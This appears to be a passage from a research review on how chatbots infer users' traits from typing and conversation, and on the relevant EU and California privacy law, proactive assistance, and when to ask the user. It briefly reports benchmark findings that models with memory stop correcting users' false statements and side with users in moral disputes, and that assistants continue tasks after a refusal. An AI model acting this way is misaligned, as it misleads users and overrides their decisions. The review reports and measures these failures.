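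Recognition would probably be harder in real chats, because the people in this test copied sentences they had just memorised and each used one device in one sitting. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of time on 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. Four recognition methods had equal error rates of 14.6% to 27.2% in the week the template was recorded, and 25.5% to 37.1% seven weeks later. The high starting errors are partly explained by the passwords' length of only 6 to 12 characters. A provider that keeps recording could also update its template to limit the effect of time.

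Stragapede and colleagues call typing a "privacy-friendly" biometric because their systems' accuracy differed little by age and gender. This offers some protection against revealing a user's age or gender, but none against linking their accounts.

### Signs of illness in typing

Parkinson's disease is the best-studied illness in this field, since it makes people's movements slower and less regular. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies and combined the results of 25. On average, programs that analysed typing detected 86% of people with Parkinson's and correctly cleared 83% of people without it. For mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease, the figures were 85% and 82%. Accuracy was lower with data from everyday life than from clinics.

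These averages are not good enough to diagnose a chatbot user. If 1 in 100 users had Parkinson's, then among 10,000 users the program would flag 86 of the 100 with the disease and 1,683 of the 9,900 without it. Only about 5% of the people it flagged would have Parkinson's.

Results also vary widely between datasets. Bondade (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, analysed about five minutes of typing from each of 85 people, 42 of them with Parkinson's. The method, which estimates how strongly a person's typing avoids fast movements, separated patients from healthy people with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Bondade tried more conventional typing measures on 80 people from another dataset, Tappy, they scored between 0.38 and 0.46, no better than chance. An earlier study that Bondade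 cites tested eight kinds of neural network on four datasets and found scores from 0.46 to 0.92.

Typing can differ between groups even when it says little about one person. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, studied 73 people with Parkinson's from the Tappy data. They measured how much each person's average hold time varied from day to day, as a fraction of that person's overall average:

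| Impact of the disease, as reported by the patient | People | Median variation | Middle half of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 33 | 0.055 | 0.043–0.070 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.082 | 0.055–0.105 |
| Severe | 10 | 0.091 | 0.055–0.140 |

Variation rose by 32% per category after adjustment for age, sex and amount of typing, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. But a person with a variation of 0.06 would be in the middle half of all three groups.

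The evidence on depression is weaker. One study in Alfalahi and colleagues' review had only 11 patients and 14 healthy participants. In *Tapping into truth* (Braund, Bal and colleagues, 2025), 895 Australian adolescents copied a text on their phones for 30 seconds and filled in a depression questionnaire. Slowed or restless movement had no significant association with typing, although researchers had long assumed that depression affects typing through these symptoms. Adolescents with more appetite problems typed slightly faster.

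Short, An and colleagues (2026) also found modest effects in a slightly larger study of adults, *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*. They followed 1,072 people for eight weeks after a visit to an emergency department. Most had been in a road accident. Slower typing was associated with more pain, mental fatigue and intrusive memories, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25. By the same bell-curve calculation as for the office workers' stress, a measure with a correlation of 0.25 would correctly place someone above or below the median about 58% of the time. The correlations with changes in symptoms were weaker, at 0.02 to 0.10.

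*Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* compares 102 patients with 24 healthy people. Most timing features differed between the two groups but correlated only weakly to moderately with clinical tests.

Weak evidence about individuals can still be worth money to a company that sorts millions of users. An advertiser might be satisfied with a group in which an illness was five times as common as in the general population, even though most of the group did not have it. Those without the illness would then have a false suggestion of it in their profiles.

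### What leaves the device

Developers can reduce this exposure by sending less from the user's device or keeping it for less time:

| Safeguard | What leaves the device | What the provider could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Record timings without the text | Every timing | Typing rhythm, and possibly identity or health |
| Summarise on the device | Averages and other features | Any trait that the features reflect |
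| Train a shared model on users' devices | Changes to the model | Possibly details of the typing behind the changes |
| Send only a coarse label | A word such as "novice" | The label and how it changes over time |
| Discard raw timings after use | Every timing, for a short time | Whatever the provider derived before deleting them |
| Add random noise | Blurred timings | Averages over many key presses |

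Omitting the text from a typing record protects what the user wrote but still exposes how she typed it. *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates and Their Associations With Symptoms* describes a phone keyboard for mood research that records when people press keys but never the content. The Tappy data also contain no typed characters, yet they showed the link between variation in typing and the impact of Parkinson's. This safeguard protects chatbot users even less, because the provider receives their messages anyway.

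Summarising data on the device did not prevent health inferences in Short and colleagues' study. The app processed the data on participants' phones, and the researchers received only the resulting features. The 943 possible variables were still enough to find the associations with pain and fatigue.

A coarser summary may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the ExPerT experiment, averaging the timings over a whole question instead of each word raised the error by about 3%. The device would then send twelve numbers per question instead of twelve per word.

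Sending only the estimated level of expertise would reveal far less than sending the typing record, because a choice among five levels carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The same model would be just as accurate running on the device, but ExPerT relied on GPT-4.1, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A smaller local model might make more mistakes, and Park and colleagues did not test one. Simple calculations are easy to run locally. Bondade's method, for example, took a median of 12 milliseconds per person on a laptop. However, some labels are more sensitive than the data behind them. An employer could misuse the label "anxious" much more easily than a list of key timings.

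In *federated learning*, devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to the model. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) proposes this for typing recognition but leaves it to future work, so its drawbacks there have not been measured. In other settings, researchers have reconstructed training data from such changes, so developers may also need to add noise.

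Adding noise is a poor way to hide a user's typing habits. If the device added random errors with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds to each hold time, it would hide the difference between a hold of 90 milliseconds and one of 110. But the error in an average over 100 key presses would be only 50/√100, or 5 milliseconds, so a provider could still learn the user's habits from a few messages. The noise would hide a brief hesitation, which a chatbot might use to adapt its next reply, better than it would hide the long-term rhythm that identifies the user.

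Users must trust the provider to discard raw timings, since it has already received them. Discarding them also prevents the provider from recalculating a user's baseline later. This may matter little, since Parkinson and colleagues' results suggest that old timings lose much of their value within weeks.

### When typing data get special protection in the EU

Key timings that a provider links to an account are personal data under the GDPR. Whether they are also biometric data depends on what the provider does with them. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. A typing template fits this definition, but a typing speed of five characters per second does not, because millions of people share it. Raw timings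 are harder to classify because they identify someone only after further processing.

Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A chatbot that uses key timings only to adjust its answers probably falls outside this rule. If the provider used the same log to check who was typing, the rule would apply.

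Article 9 also protects data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, and the EU Court of Justice has extended this protection to facts that can be inferred. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, and the Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data.

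The Court went further in two later cases. In C-252/21 (2023), which concerned Meta's collection of data from other websites and apps, it held that the protection applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was looking for it. In C-21/23 (2024), it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them.

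By this reasoning, a label such as "possible Parkinson's" would be health data for everyone given it, including the 95% in the earlier example who did not have the disease. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends. If every record that could reveal an illness counted as health data, most typing logs and many ordinary chats would need the same protection.

### The right to see and correct an inference

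Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, which can include opinions about them. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the right of access also list the results of a personalisation process among the inferred data that companies should disclose. A provider that stores "novice" or "probably anxious" about a user should therefore disclose that label on request, but it has nothing to disclose if the system used the guess for one reply and then discarded it.

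Correcting an inference can be harder than seeing it. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data, but the Court said in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so exam candidates cannot use this right to change their wrong answers. A provider might similarly argue that "60% likely to be anxious" is an accurate record of its estimate. The user could still ask to add her own statement, request deletion or, in some cases, object to the processing.

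The right to take data to another service is narrower. EU regulators interpret it as covering what a person typed and the behaviour a service observed, but not what the service inferred. A user might therefore be able to transfer her key timings to another chatbot, but not the level of expertise that the first chatbot inferred from them.

### Emotions inferred from keystrokes or from text

Under the EU's AI Act, whether an AI system may lawfully infer someone's mood can depend on the evidence it uses and where it operates. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from such data, in line with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. In the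 guidelines' examples, inferring emotions from how someone types falls under the ban, but inferring them from written text does not.

A hospital's chatbot could therefore lawfully infer from the words "I can't stop looking it up" that a nurse is anxious, but not from her pauses and backspaces, which are usually much weaker evidence. The Act's recitals give two reasons for the ban: the weak scientific basis and limited reliability of emotion recognition, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The results on stress and typing support the first reason.

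The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. According to the guidelines, it does not permit employers to monitor stress generally at work, or to use systems there that detect burnout or depression. The ban does not cover detecting tiredness, because the Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. It would not apply to ExPerT's estimates of expertise either, since expertise is not an emotion.

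The guidelines are not binding, and the Court may interpret the ban differently. The meaning of "biometric data" is one likely point of dispute. The AI Act's definition omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm identification, although under a recital the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. A typing speed too common to identify anyone might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

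Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition from typing but classes it as high-risk, and anyone who uses such a system must generally inform the people exposed to it. A 2026 amendment, described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. The delay does not apply to the ban at work and in education.

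A separate ban in Article 5(1)(g) applies in all settings and covers systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on this list, so the main restriction on inferring an illness from typing is Article 9 of the GDPR.

### Inferences under California law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly treats some inferences as personal information, whereas the GDPR leaves their status largely to interpretation. The CCPA covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, abilities and similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, even those they generated internally. They do not have to reveal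 trade secrets, such as the algorithm behind an inference.

The CCPA also lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information as an example of biometric information. As in the EU, purpose matters, because the definition covers data that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity.

California's protection for sensitive information is weaker because the user generally has to act to get it. Article 9 of the GDPR requires explicit consent or another exception before such information is processed, whereas the CCPA lets people tell a business to limit its use of information about their health or of biometric information that identifies them. They can demand this only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about them.

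Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information. But their right to deletion covers information the business collected from them, so a chatbot provider might not have to delete an inference it made itself. The CCPA also has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions from typing at work or in education.

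## Anticipating needs during a conversation

Even when a provider is free to infer something about a user, it may do so too late to help. Makridis and colleagues write that implicit personalisation falls short particularly in anticipating what users need. "Anticipating" can mean adjusting the chatbot's next answer, predicting what the user will ask next, or acting before the user asks for anything.

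### Adjusting, predicting and acting first

| Ability | Example | What the system has to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the current answer | Explaining a heart scan gently to a frightened patient | Her state and knowledge now | Seconds |
| Predicting the next request | Suggesting questions for her cardiologist | What she is trying to do | Until she has read the answer |
| Acting before she asks | Telling her that an earlier appointment has become free | Her plans, and when she accepts interruptions | Minutes to days |

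A chatbot may be able to adjust its current answer without any stored profile. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that varies how long it waits before replying. They took its rules from 289 moments in ten recorded counselling conversations. For example, it waits longer after a message that expresses strong distress and answers a request for information immediately. Fifty people talked to this chatbot or to one that did not adapt its pace. Those who used the adaptive version rated it as more human-like and the conversation as smoother, and they disclosed more about themselves. The system based each pause on what the user had written, much as ExPerT makes a new estimate of expertise for each question.

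OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "composer predictions", a test feature that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, in October. After Codex replies, a suggestion for the user's next message may appear in the text box. The user can accept it with one key and edit it before sending, and a wrong suggestion takes little time to read and ignore. The prediction depends on the current conversation, which is probably more informative than a profile when the next step follows from the task.

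Acting before the user asks is harder because the system must also judge whether the moment is right. Mistakes are also worse, since they interrupt someone who asked for nothing.

### What slows a profile down

A conversation with a new user may end before the system has learned enough about them. After six turns, Chen and colleagues' dashboard still misidentified users' age, gender or education about a fifth of the time. Successful conversations in *MonitrLLM* averaged roughly half that length. ProfiLLM adjusts its scores after a single message, but at first this made the scores less accurate for users with intermediate knowledge.

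Preferences can also change within a session, as they did when participants in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study moved their personality sliders back and forth. A system that averages over many messages is less likely to overreact to one odd remark, but slower to adapt to a real change.

Inference takes time, so if the system updates the user's profile before each answer, she has to wait longer. Updating it while she reads the previous answer would avoid the extra wait, but each answer would then rely on a profile that leaves out her latest message. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools. This shortens the wait, but if the system infers halfway through an answer that a patient is frightened, she has already read an opening written in a clinical tone.

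Even a complete and instantly available profile may not contain what the system needs. Xu and colleagues distinguish behavioural preferences, such as tone, which are often stable across tasks, from topical ones, which vary more with the context. Suppose a nurse wants technical answers in 80% of her conversations and plain ones in the other 20%, when she asks on her father's behalf. A system that always follows her usual preference is right 80% of the time. Another year of history would give a more precise estimate of that percentage but wouldn't show which conversations are for her father, whereas the system could tell immediately if she wrote "my dad wants to know".

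### An assistant trained on simulated people

One way to deal with the cold start is to learn what people generally want before meeting a particular user. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant this way. They drew 1,000 artificial adults from a collection based on US census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, a simulated assistant offered help. The simulated person judged the offer and described what would have been better. This produced about 100,000 training examples, with the preferences sorted into five categories:

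| Category | Example of a preference |
|---|---|
| Timing | News of deliveries only after 6 pm on weekdays |
| Priorities | Saving energy before convenience |
| Autonomy | Asking before any purchase over $50 |
| Communication style | Short replies without explanations |
| Context | Different lighting in the bedroom and the living room |

Five people checked 600 of the examples. Of their 1,000 ratings, 67% were "usable", 25% "borderline" and 8% "unusable". They judged whether the preferences were plausible, which does not show that real people would react the same way.

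A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned from these examples which categories matter in a situation and how to respond. It then adapts to its user without further training. After each offer, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate it from 1 to 5 in each category, and explain what was wrong. The system treats a rejected or ignored offer, or a rating below 3, as a sign that it made a mistake. For each category k, it compares the model's internal activity on the wording the user wanted with its activity on the response she disliked:

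vₖ = mean activity (wanted) − mean activity (unwanted).

While the model writes its next response, the system adds these directions to its activity. Bo and colleagues' luxury slider works the same way, but here feedback sets the strength of each direction. The strength grows with repeated complaints, up to a limit, and shrinks when no recent feedback supports it. If a nurse rejects two reminders and writes "not during my shift", the correction for timing becomes stronger. But once the reminders stop, she has no reason to complain, so the correction could fade and the reminders return. Xuan and colleagues found no clear decline over 500 simulated interactions per person, but simulated users may give feedback more reliably than busy real users. The researchers also acknowledge that a user may ignore an offer because she is distracted rather than because she dislikes it.

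In simulations, the untrained model correctly chose between speaking and staying silent 14% of the time, compared with 82% after the general training and about 88% with individual feedback. The 14% is a poor baseline, because at least one of two fixed strategies, always speaking or always staying silent, must be right at least half the time. In situations unlike those in the training data, the extra gain from individual feedback was not statistically significant.

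The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. The 88% figure came from tests with GPT-4.1 as the user, which had also helped to create the training data. The assistant chose correctly 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 as the user, and only 40% with Llama-3.1-70B. Training the assistant on 100 personas instead of 10 helped a good deal, but going from 100 to 1,000 slightly lowered the scores for timing and quality.

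Xuan and colleagues then ran two studies with the same 34 people. In the first, each participant looked at ten illustrated everyday situations and, for each one, chose between a response from the personalised assistant and one from an assistant without personalisation. They preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

The 95% confidence interval for the 62% would run from about 57% to 67% if all 340 choices were independent. But choices by the same person tend to be alike. The most cautious calculation counts each participant as a single observation and gives an interval of 46% to 78%. That range includes the level expected by chance, and Xuan and colleagues present the 62% as descriptive evidence only.

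A larger problem is that the assistant had tailored its responses to invented people whose preferences the participants did not know. The study therefore suggests that the trained assistant's behaviour suited people in general somewhat better, but it cannot show that the assistant anticipated what these 34 participants wanted. Their comments do confirm that timing matters, since they rejected reasonable suggestions that came too early or too late.

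In the second study, participants went through ten situations and rated the assistant after each. One group had an assistant that never changed, one had an assistant that adapted to their ratings, and one had an assistant that alternated between the two. The group with the adaptive assistant gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and overall satisfaction. Several people with the unchanging assistant noticed that their feedback seemed to make no difference. With about 11 people in each group, the study was too small to test these differences properly. The adaptive assistant also learned from ratings that participants gave on purpose, so any benefit comes partly from explicit personalisation.

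### Useful offers and unwanted interruptions

Suppose an assistant has 500 opportunities to speak to a patient in a month, and she would welcome help at 20 of them. It speaks 25 times, and she welcomes 15 of its offers. *Precision* is the share of offers that are welcome, here 15/25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of the moments for help that the assistant uses, here 15/20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

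F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

Another assistant might speak only ten times and be welcome every time. Its precision would be 100% and its recall 50%, which also gives an F1 score of 0.67. The patient would probably notice the difference, because this assistant never bothers her for nothing, while the other does so ten times. *HALO* (2026) cites an F1 score of 66.47% from a 2024 study of proactive assistance, but either kind of assistant could have a score like that.

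The rate of false interventions can also be misleading. The first assistant speaks at 10 of the 480 moments when it should stay silent, a rate of only 2%, but 40% of the offers the patient sees are unwanted.

Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore score help and restraint separately. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) measures how often a system speaks when someone needs assistance and how often it speaks when nobody does. If the person has refused help, silence earns full marks. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, calls a missed opportunity to help "false passivity". In one case, the assistant did nothing at 8:10 a.m., when its simulated user normally checks the weather in Beijing. The benchmark also records tasks that an assistant starts without good reason or continues after a refusal. *HALO* also addresses how far an assistant should go, since a user may welcome a warning about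 a calendar clash but not want the assistant to cancel one of the appointments.

Systems still do poorly when a test requires both. *MemoProAgent* (2026) presents a benchmark that combines video from a person's point of view with a year of personal memories, many of them irrelevant. A system gets credit only if it says the right thing at the right time and stays silent otherwise. Accuracy started below 10%. The paper's method searches the memories and then decides whether what it finds justifies an interruption, not just whether it is relevant. This raised accuracy to 38% with GPT-5.3-Chat, and the best version, which had further training, reached 42.4%. An idealised system scored 96%, so the task is not impossible.

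In these tests, someone other than the interrupted user usually judges whether an interruption is welcome. In *ProACT* (2026), a language model judges whether the assistant disrupts a group chat. *Proactive Computing* (2026) argues that the field has no standardised benchmarks yet and that future ones should also measure users' trust, control over the system and privacy exposure.

### Products that act unasked

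ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in 2025, avoided the time pressure of a conversation by working overnight. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the system researched topics once a day and showed the results the next morning as short summaries. Someone who had asked about an urban garden and was known to love tomatoes might receive advice on the best variety to plant. Pulse required memory to be on and could use Gmail and a calendar if the user allowed it. It combined inferences from this information with explicit input, since users could rate each summary and say in the evening what they wanted the next day.

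OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026, and Begeek's *ChatGPT lance un hub dédié pour gérer les tâches programmées* (2026) reports that Pro subscribers kept it for another 14 days. OpenAI says it learned that proactive features work best when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer them. It mentions "strong engagement" with scheduled tasks, which replaced Pulse, but gives no figures for how many of Pulse's suggestions people used, ignored or found wrong.

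With a scheduled task, the user states what to watch for, so the system has much less to guess about her goals and mainly has to decide when there is something to report. 9to5Mac reports that these tasks can check the web and connected apps, run at most once an hour and notify users only of something worthwhile. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) add that, since August, a new email or Slack message can also trigger a task for some paying users. But if a user asks for daily suggestions based on her past chats and emails, the system again has to infer what would interest her.

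OpenAI's newer assistants, called dots, have more freedom. The company's *Introducing dots*, from September 2026, describes them as always-on agents, and in October they began sending unprompted text messages to some users in the United States. In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that they were available worldwide on the Plus plan. It gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user recently bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the dot needs a purchase record and a current price, but hardly any information about the user's personality.

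Asking for approval limits the damage from a wrong guess, but each request interrupts the user. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company restricted dots to Pro subscribers at first because dots need a lot of computing power and because it wanted to learn how people would use them.

### Profiles applied where they do not belong

A chatbot with a profile may use it even when the request has nothing to do with it. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call this over-personalisation. They wrote 1,700 test questions based on long conversations involving 20 people, and compared six language models with and without memory. Memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, with two of the memory systems (higher scores are better):

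| What the test measures | No memory | Simple search of past chats | MemU, which builds a summary of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving personal facts out of unrelated answers | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| The same, when the question only seems related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Varying its answers to different questions | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Correcting the user's false statements | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
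| Not always taking the user's side in a moral dispute | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Rejecting events that the user never mentioned before | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

The first two rows exaggerate the effect, because a model without memory has no personal facts to bring up. The fall in corrections of false statements is more worrying, because a model can recognise a factual error without remembering the user. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to provoke these mistakes, which are probably less common in ordinary use.

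Part of the cause seems to be that memory systems return something even when they hold nothing relevant. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. Systems that summarise the user did worse than a simple search, although one of them, MemOS, was much better at recalling facts in a separate test (78% against 49%). A system can therefore recall facts well without judging well when to use them. Xuan and colleagues found something similar. In familiar situations, adding a simulated user's five most relevant recent interactions to the prompt lowered the quality ratings by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

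A profile can also introduce stereotypes, as in Chen and colleagues' example of the flights to Hawaii, but *OP-Bench* does not test for them. Wang and colleagues, however, found few clear differences by race or gender in real accounts. Xuan and colleagues warn that artificial personas may contain stereotyped links between people's backgrounds and their behaviour. An assistant trained on such personas could apply those assumptions to every new user, before it has any history with which to correct them.

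*APM-Bench* (2026) instructs models to use past preferences only when they materially improve help in the current situation, but this rule is hard to follow. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the retrieved memories, which helped only partly and often made the models worse at using personal information when they should. A filter strict enough to leave out the patient's heart scan when she asks what to cook for dinner might also leave out the low-salt diet her cardiologist recommended.

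## Deciding when to ask and when to infer

A chatbot with a guess about its user can act on the guess, ask the user about it, or give an answer that does not depend on it. Researchers at Microsoft studied a similar choice in the 1990s, for software that offered help without being asked.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

The Lumière project, which began in 1993, inferred Excel users' needs from their actions. The signs included searching through several menus and pausing after a burst of activity (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, *The Lumière Project*, 1998). The system combined these signs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The network allowed for the possibility that a user had paused because they were distracted. A chatbot should likewise allow for the possibility that a user who is slow to reply may be distracted.

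The researchers first had hidden experts watch people's screens and type advice to them. The experts were often unsure what people were trying to do, and bad advice hindered users. Some users tried whatever feature the advice mentioned, which convinced the experts that they had guessed right, so they sent more advice like it.

The prototype calculated the probability that the user would welcome help, and opened a small window only when that probability passed a threshold. A "volume control" in the window let users change the threshold. If they ignored the window, it disappeared with a brief apology.

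Microsoft left this threshold out of the Office Assistant, the animated character it released with Office 97. The Assistant used Bayesian methods to work out what users needed when they asked for help. But according to Horvitz's own account, *Lumiere Project*, it used a simpler set of rules to decide when to offer tips unprompted, and the researchers had worried that this would distract people.

### Two thresholds

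Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) extends the idea to asking the user. Its example is LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user would want to open a calendar or schedule an appointment. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or act without asking.

Each combination of what the system does and what the user wants has a utility, a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). These figures are invented:

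| What the system does | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected utility of an option is

p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted).

This gives p for opening the calendar, 0.7 + 0.1p for asking and 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when p is below 33%, asking is best between 33% and 78%, and opening the calendar is best above 78%. If the system could not ask, the threshold for opening the calendar would be 56%.

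The thresholds depend on the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of the user's work. If this raises the utility of an unwanted calendar from 0 to 0.3, the threshold for opening it falls from 78% to 67%. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

### A rule for chatbots

A chatbot has to respond when a user asks it a question, but it can give a general answer. Horvitz recommends that a system "doing less" under uncertainty should still do it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not identify the day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* similarly advises developers to have AI products ask the user or offer a more limited service.

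People make the same choice in conversation. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would answer a customer who wanted to know what drinks a bar had. When the bar had four drinks, not knowing the customer's taste made participants more likely to list them all. When it had eight, the same uncertainty made them more likely to ask what the customer wanted.

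For a chatbot, a simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c + e,

where p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, c is the cost of the question to the user, and e is any privacy exposure that asking adds. Suppose a wrong guess costs 1 and a question costs 0.2, with no added exposure. At 70% confidence the expected loss is 0.3, so the system should ask. At 85% it is 0.15, so the system should act on its guess. The threshold is 80%.

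A general answer about the heart scan might begin in plain words and put the clinical details further down. If this costs every reader 0.25, because part of the answer is not meant for them, the options compare as follows:

| Situation | Act on the guess | Ask | General answer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% confidence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 85% confidence | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Act |
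| 85%, with the answer reused in ten conversations | 1.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | Ask |
| 70%, about a sensitive fact | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 | General answer |
| 85% stated, but right only 70% of the time | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Ask |

If the system can reuse the answer in ten conversations, it should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. This assumes the user's preference stays the same and she never corrects a wrong guess. If she corrected it in the first conversation, asking would be much less beneficial.

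Both asking and guessing carry a higher loss when the fact is sensitive. Suppose the chatbot is deciding whether to ask the patient if she has an anxiety disorder, and her answer would add 0.2 for exposure. Asking then has a loss of 0.4, more than the expected loss of 0.3 from acting on a guess at 70% confidence, so the system should not ask. But storing the guess also creates exposure. If that adds 0.15, the loss from acting on the guess rises to 0.45, and asking becomes the better of the two. The general answer, with a loss of 0.25, is better than either because it requires no question or guess.

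### When the system is wrong about its own confidence

The rule fails if a system's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence on general questions averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. With the costs above, a system using the 88% figure would act without asking, although 79% is just low enough to justify a question.

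The mismatch between confidence and accuracy can be much larger when models guess about people. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and had them match each one to its author's age and gender. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance, but its average confidence was 88%. Under the rule, it would act at that confidence, and its expected loss would be 0.77 instead of the 0.12 its confidence implies. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but only 67% confident, so it would have asked unnecessary questions. Lee chose texts that contradict stereotypes about age, and three texts are too few to show how common such errors are.

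Confidence also helps little if it is about the same for right and wrong guesses. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a fairly small model predicted users' likes with 54% accuracy. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold would separate right guesses from wrong ones well.

Careful instructions may make a system's confidence scores more reliable. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that infers facts about people from their screens and gives high scores only to inferences with explicit, direct evidence. The paper reports that these scores were conservative and generally matched accuracy. A provider could also check how often guesses at a given level of confidence are right, and use that figure in the rule for deciding when to ask.

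For preferences hidden in ordinary requests, p may be low in practice. Even at 55%, the top of the range that Jiang and colleagues give for GPT-5 models, the expected loss from guessing is 0.45. Guessing would be the better choice only if the loss from asking a question were more than twice the value assumed here.

### Questions and corrections

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of the rule in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Their system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much that answer would improve the result. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

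In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as a system that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences.

REVOIR also accounts for users correcting wrong answers. In a question-answering test with simulated users, it asked fewer questions when users could correct it. Suppose the user always notices a wrong guess, and correcting it incurs a loss of 0.3. At 70% confidence, the expected loss falls from 0.3 to 0.09, so the system should act without asking. If the user notices only half of the wrong guesses, the expected loss is 0.195, almost the same as the loss from asking a question. Corrections can therefore replace questions only when users can easily see that something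 is wrong. Users can easily tell when an explanation is too technical, but have more trouble noticing a missing option, such as the direct flights in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### Combining the methods

Developers can combine asking and inferring in several ways:

| Combination | What it saves the user | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Infer, then confirm | Describing a preference from scratch | The guess, which a "yes" turns into a confirmed fact |
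| Ask once, then watch for change | Answering the same question again | The stored answer and a continuing record of behaviour |
| Infer only within a session | Setting up and checking a profile | The guess during the session, and any chat logs the provider keeps |
| Show the profile for editing | Writing a profile, and some later corrections | Everything in the profile, including to others who use the account |

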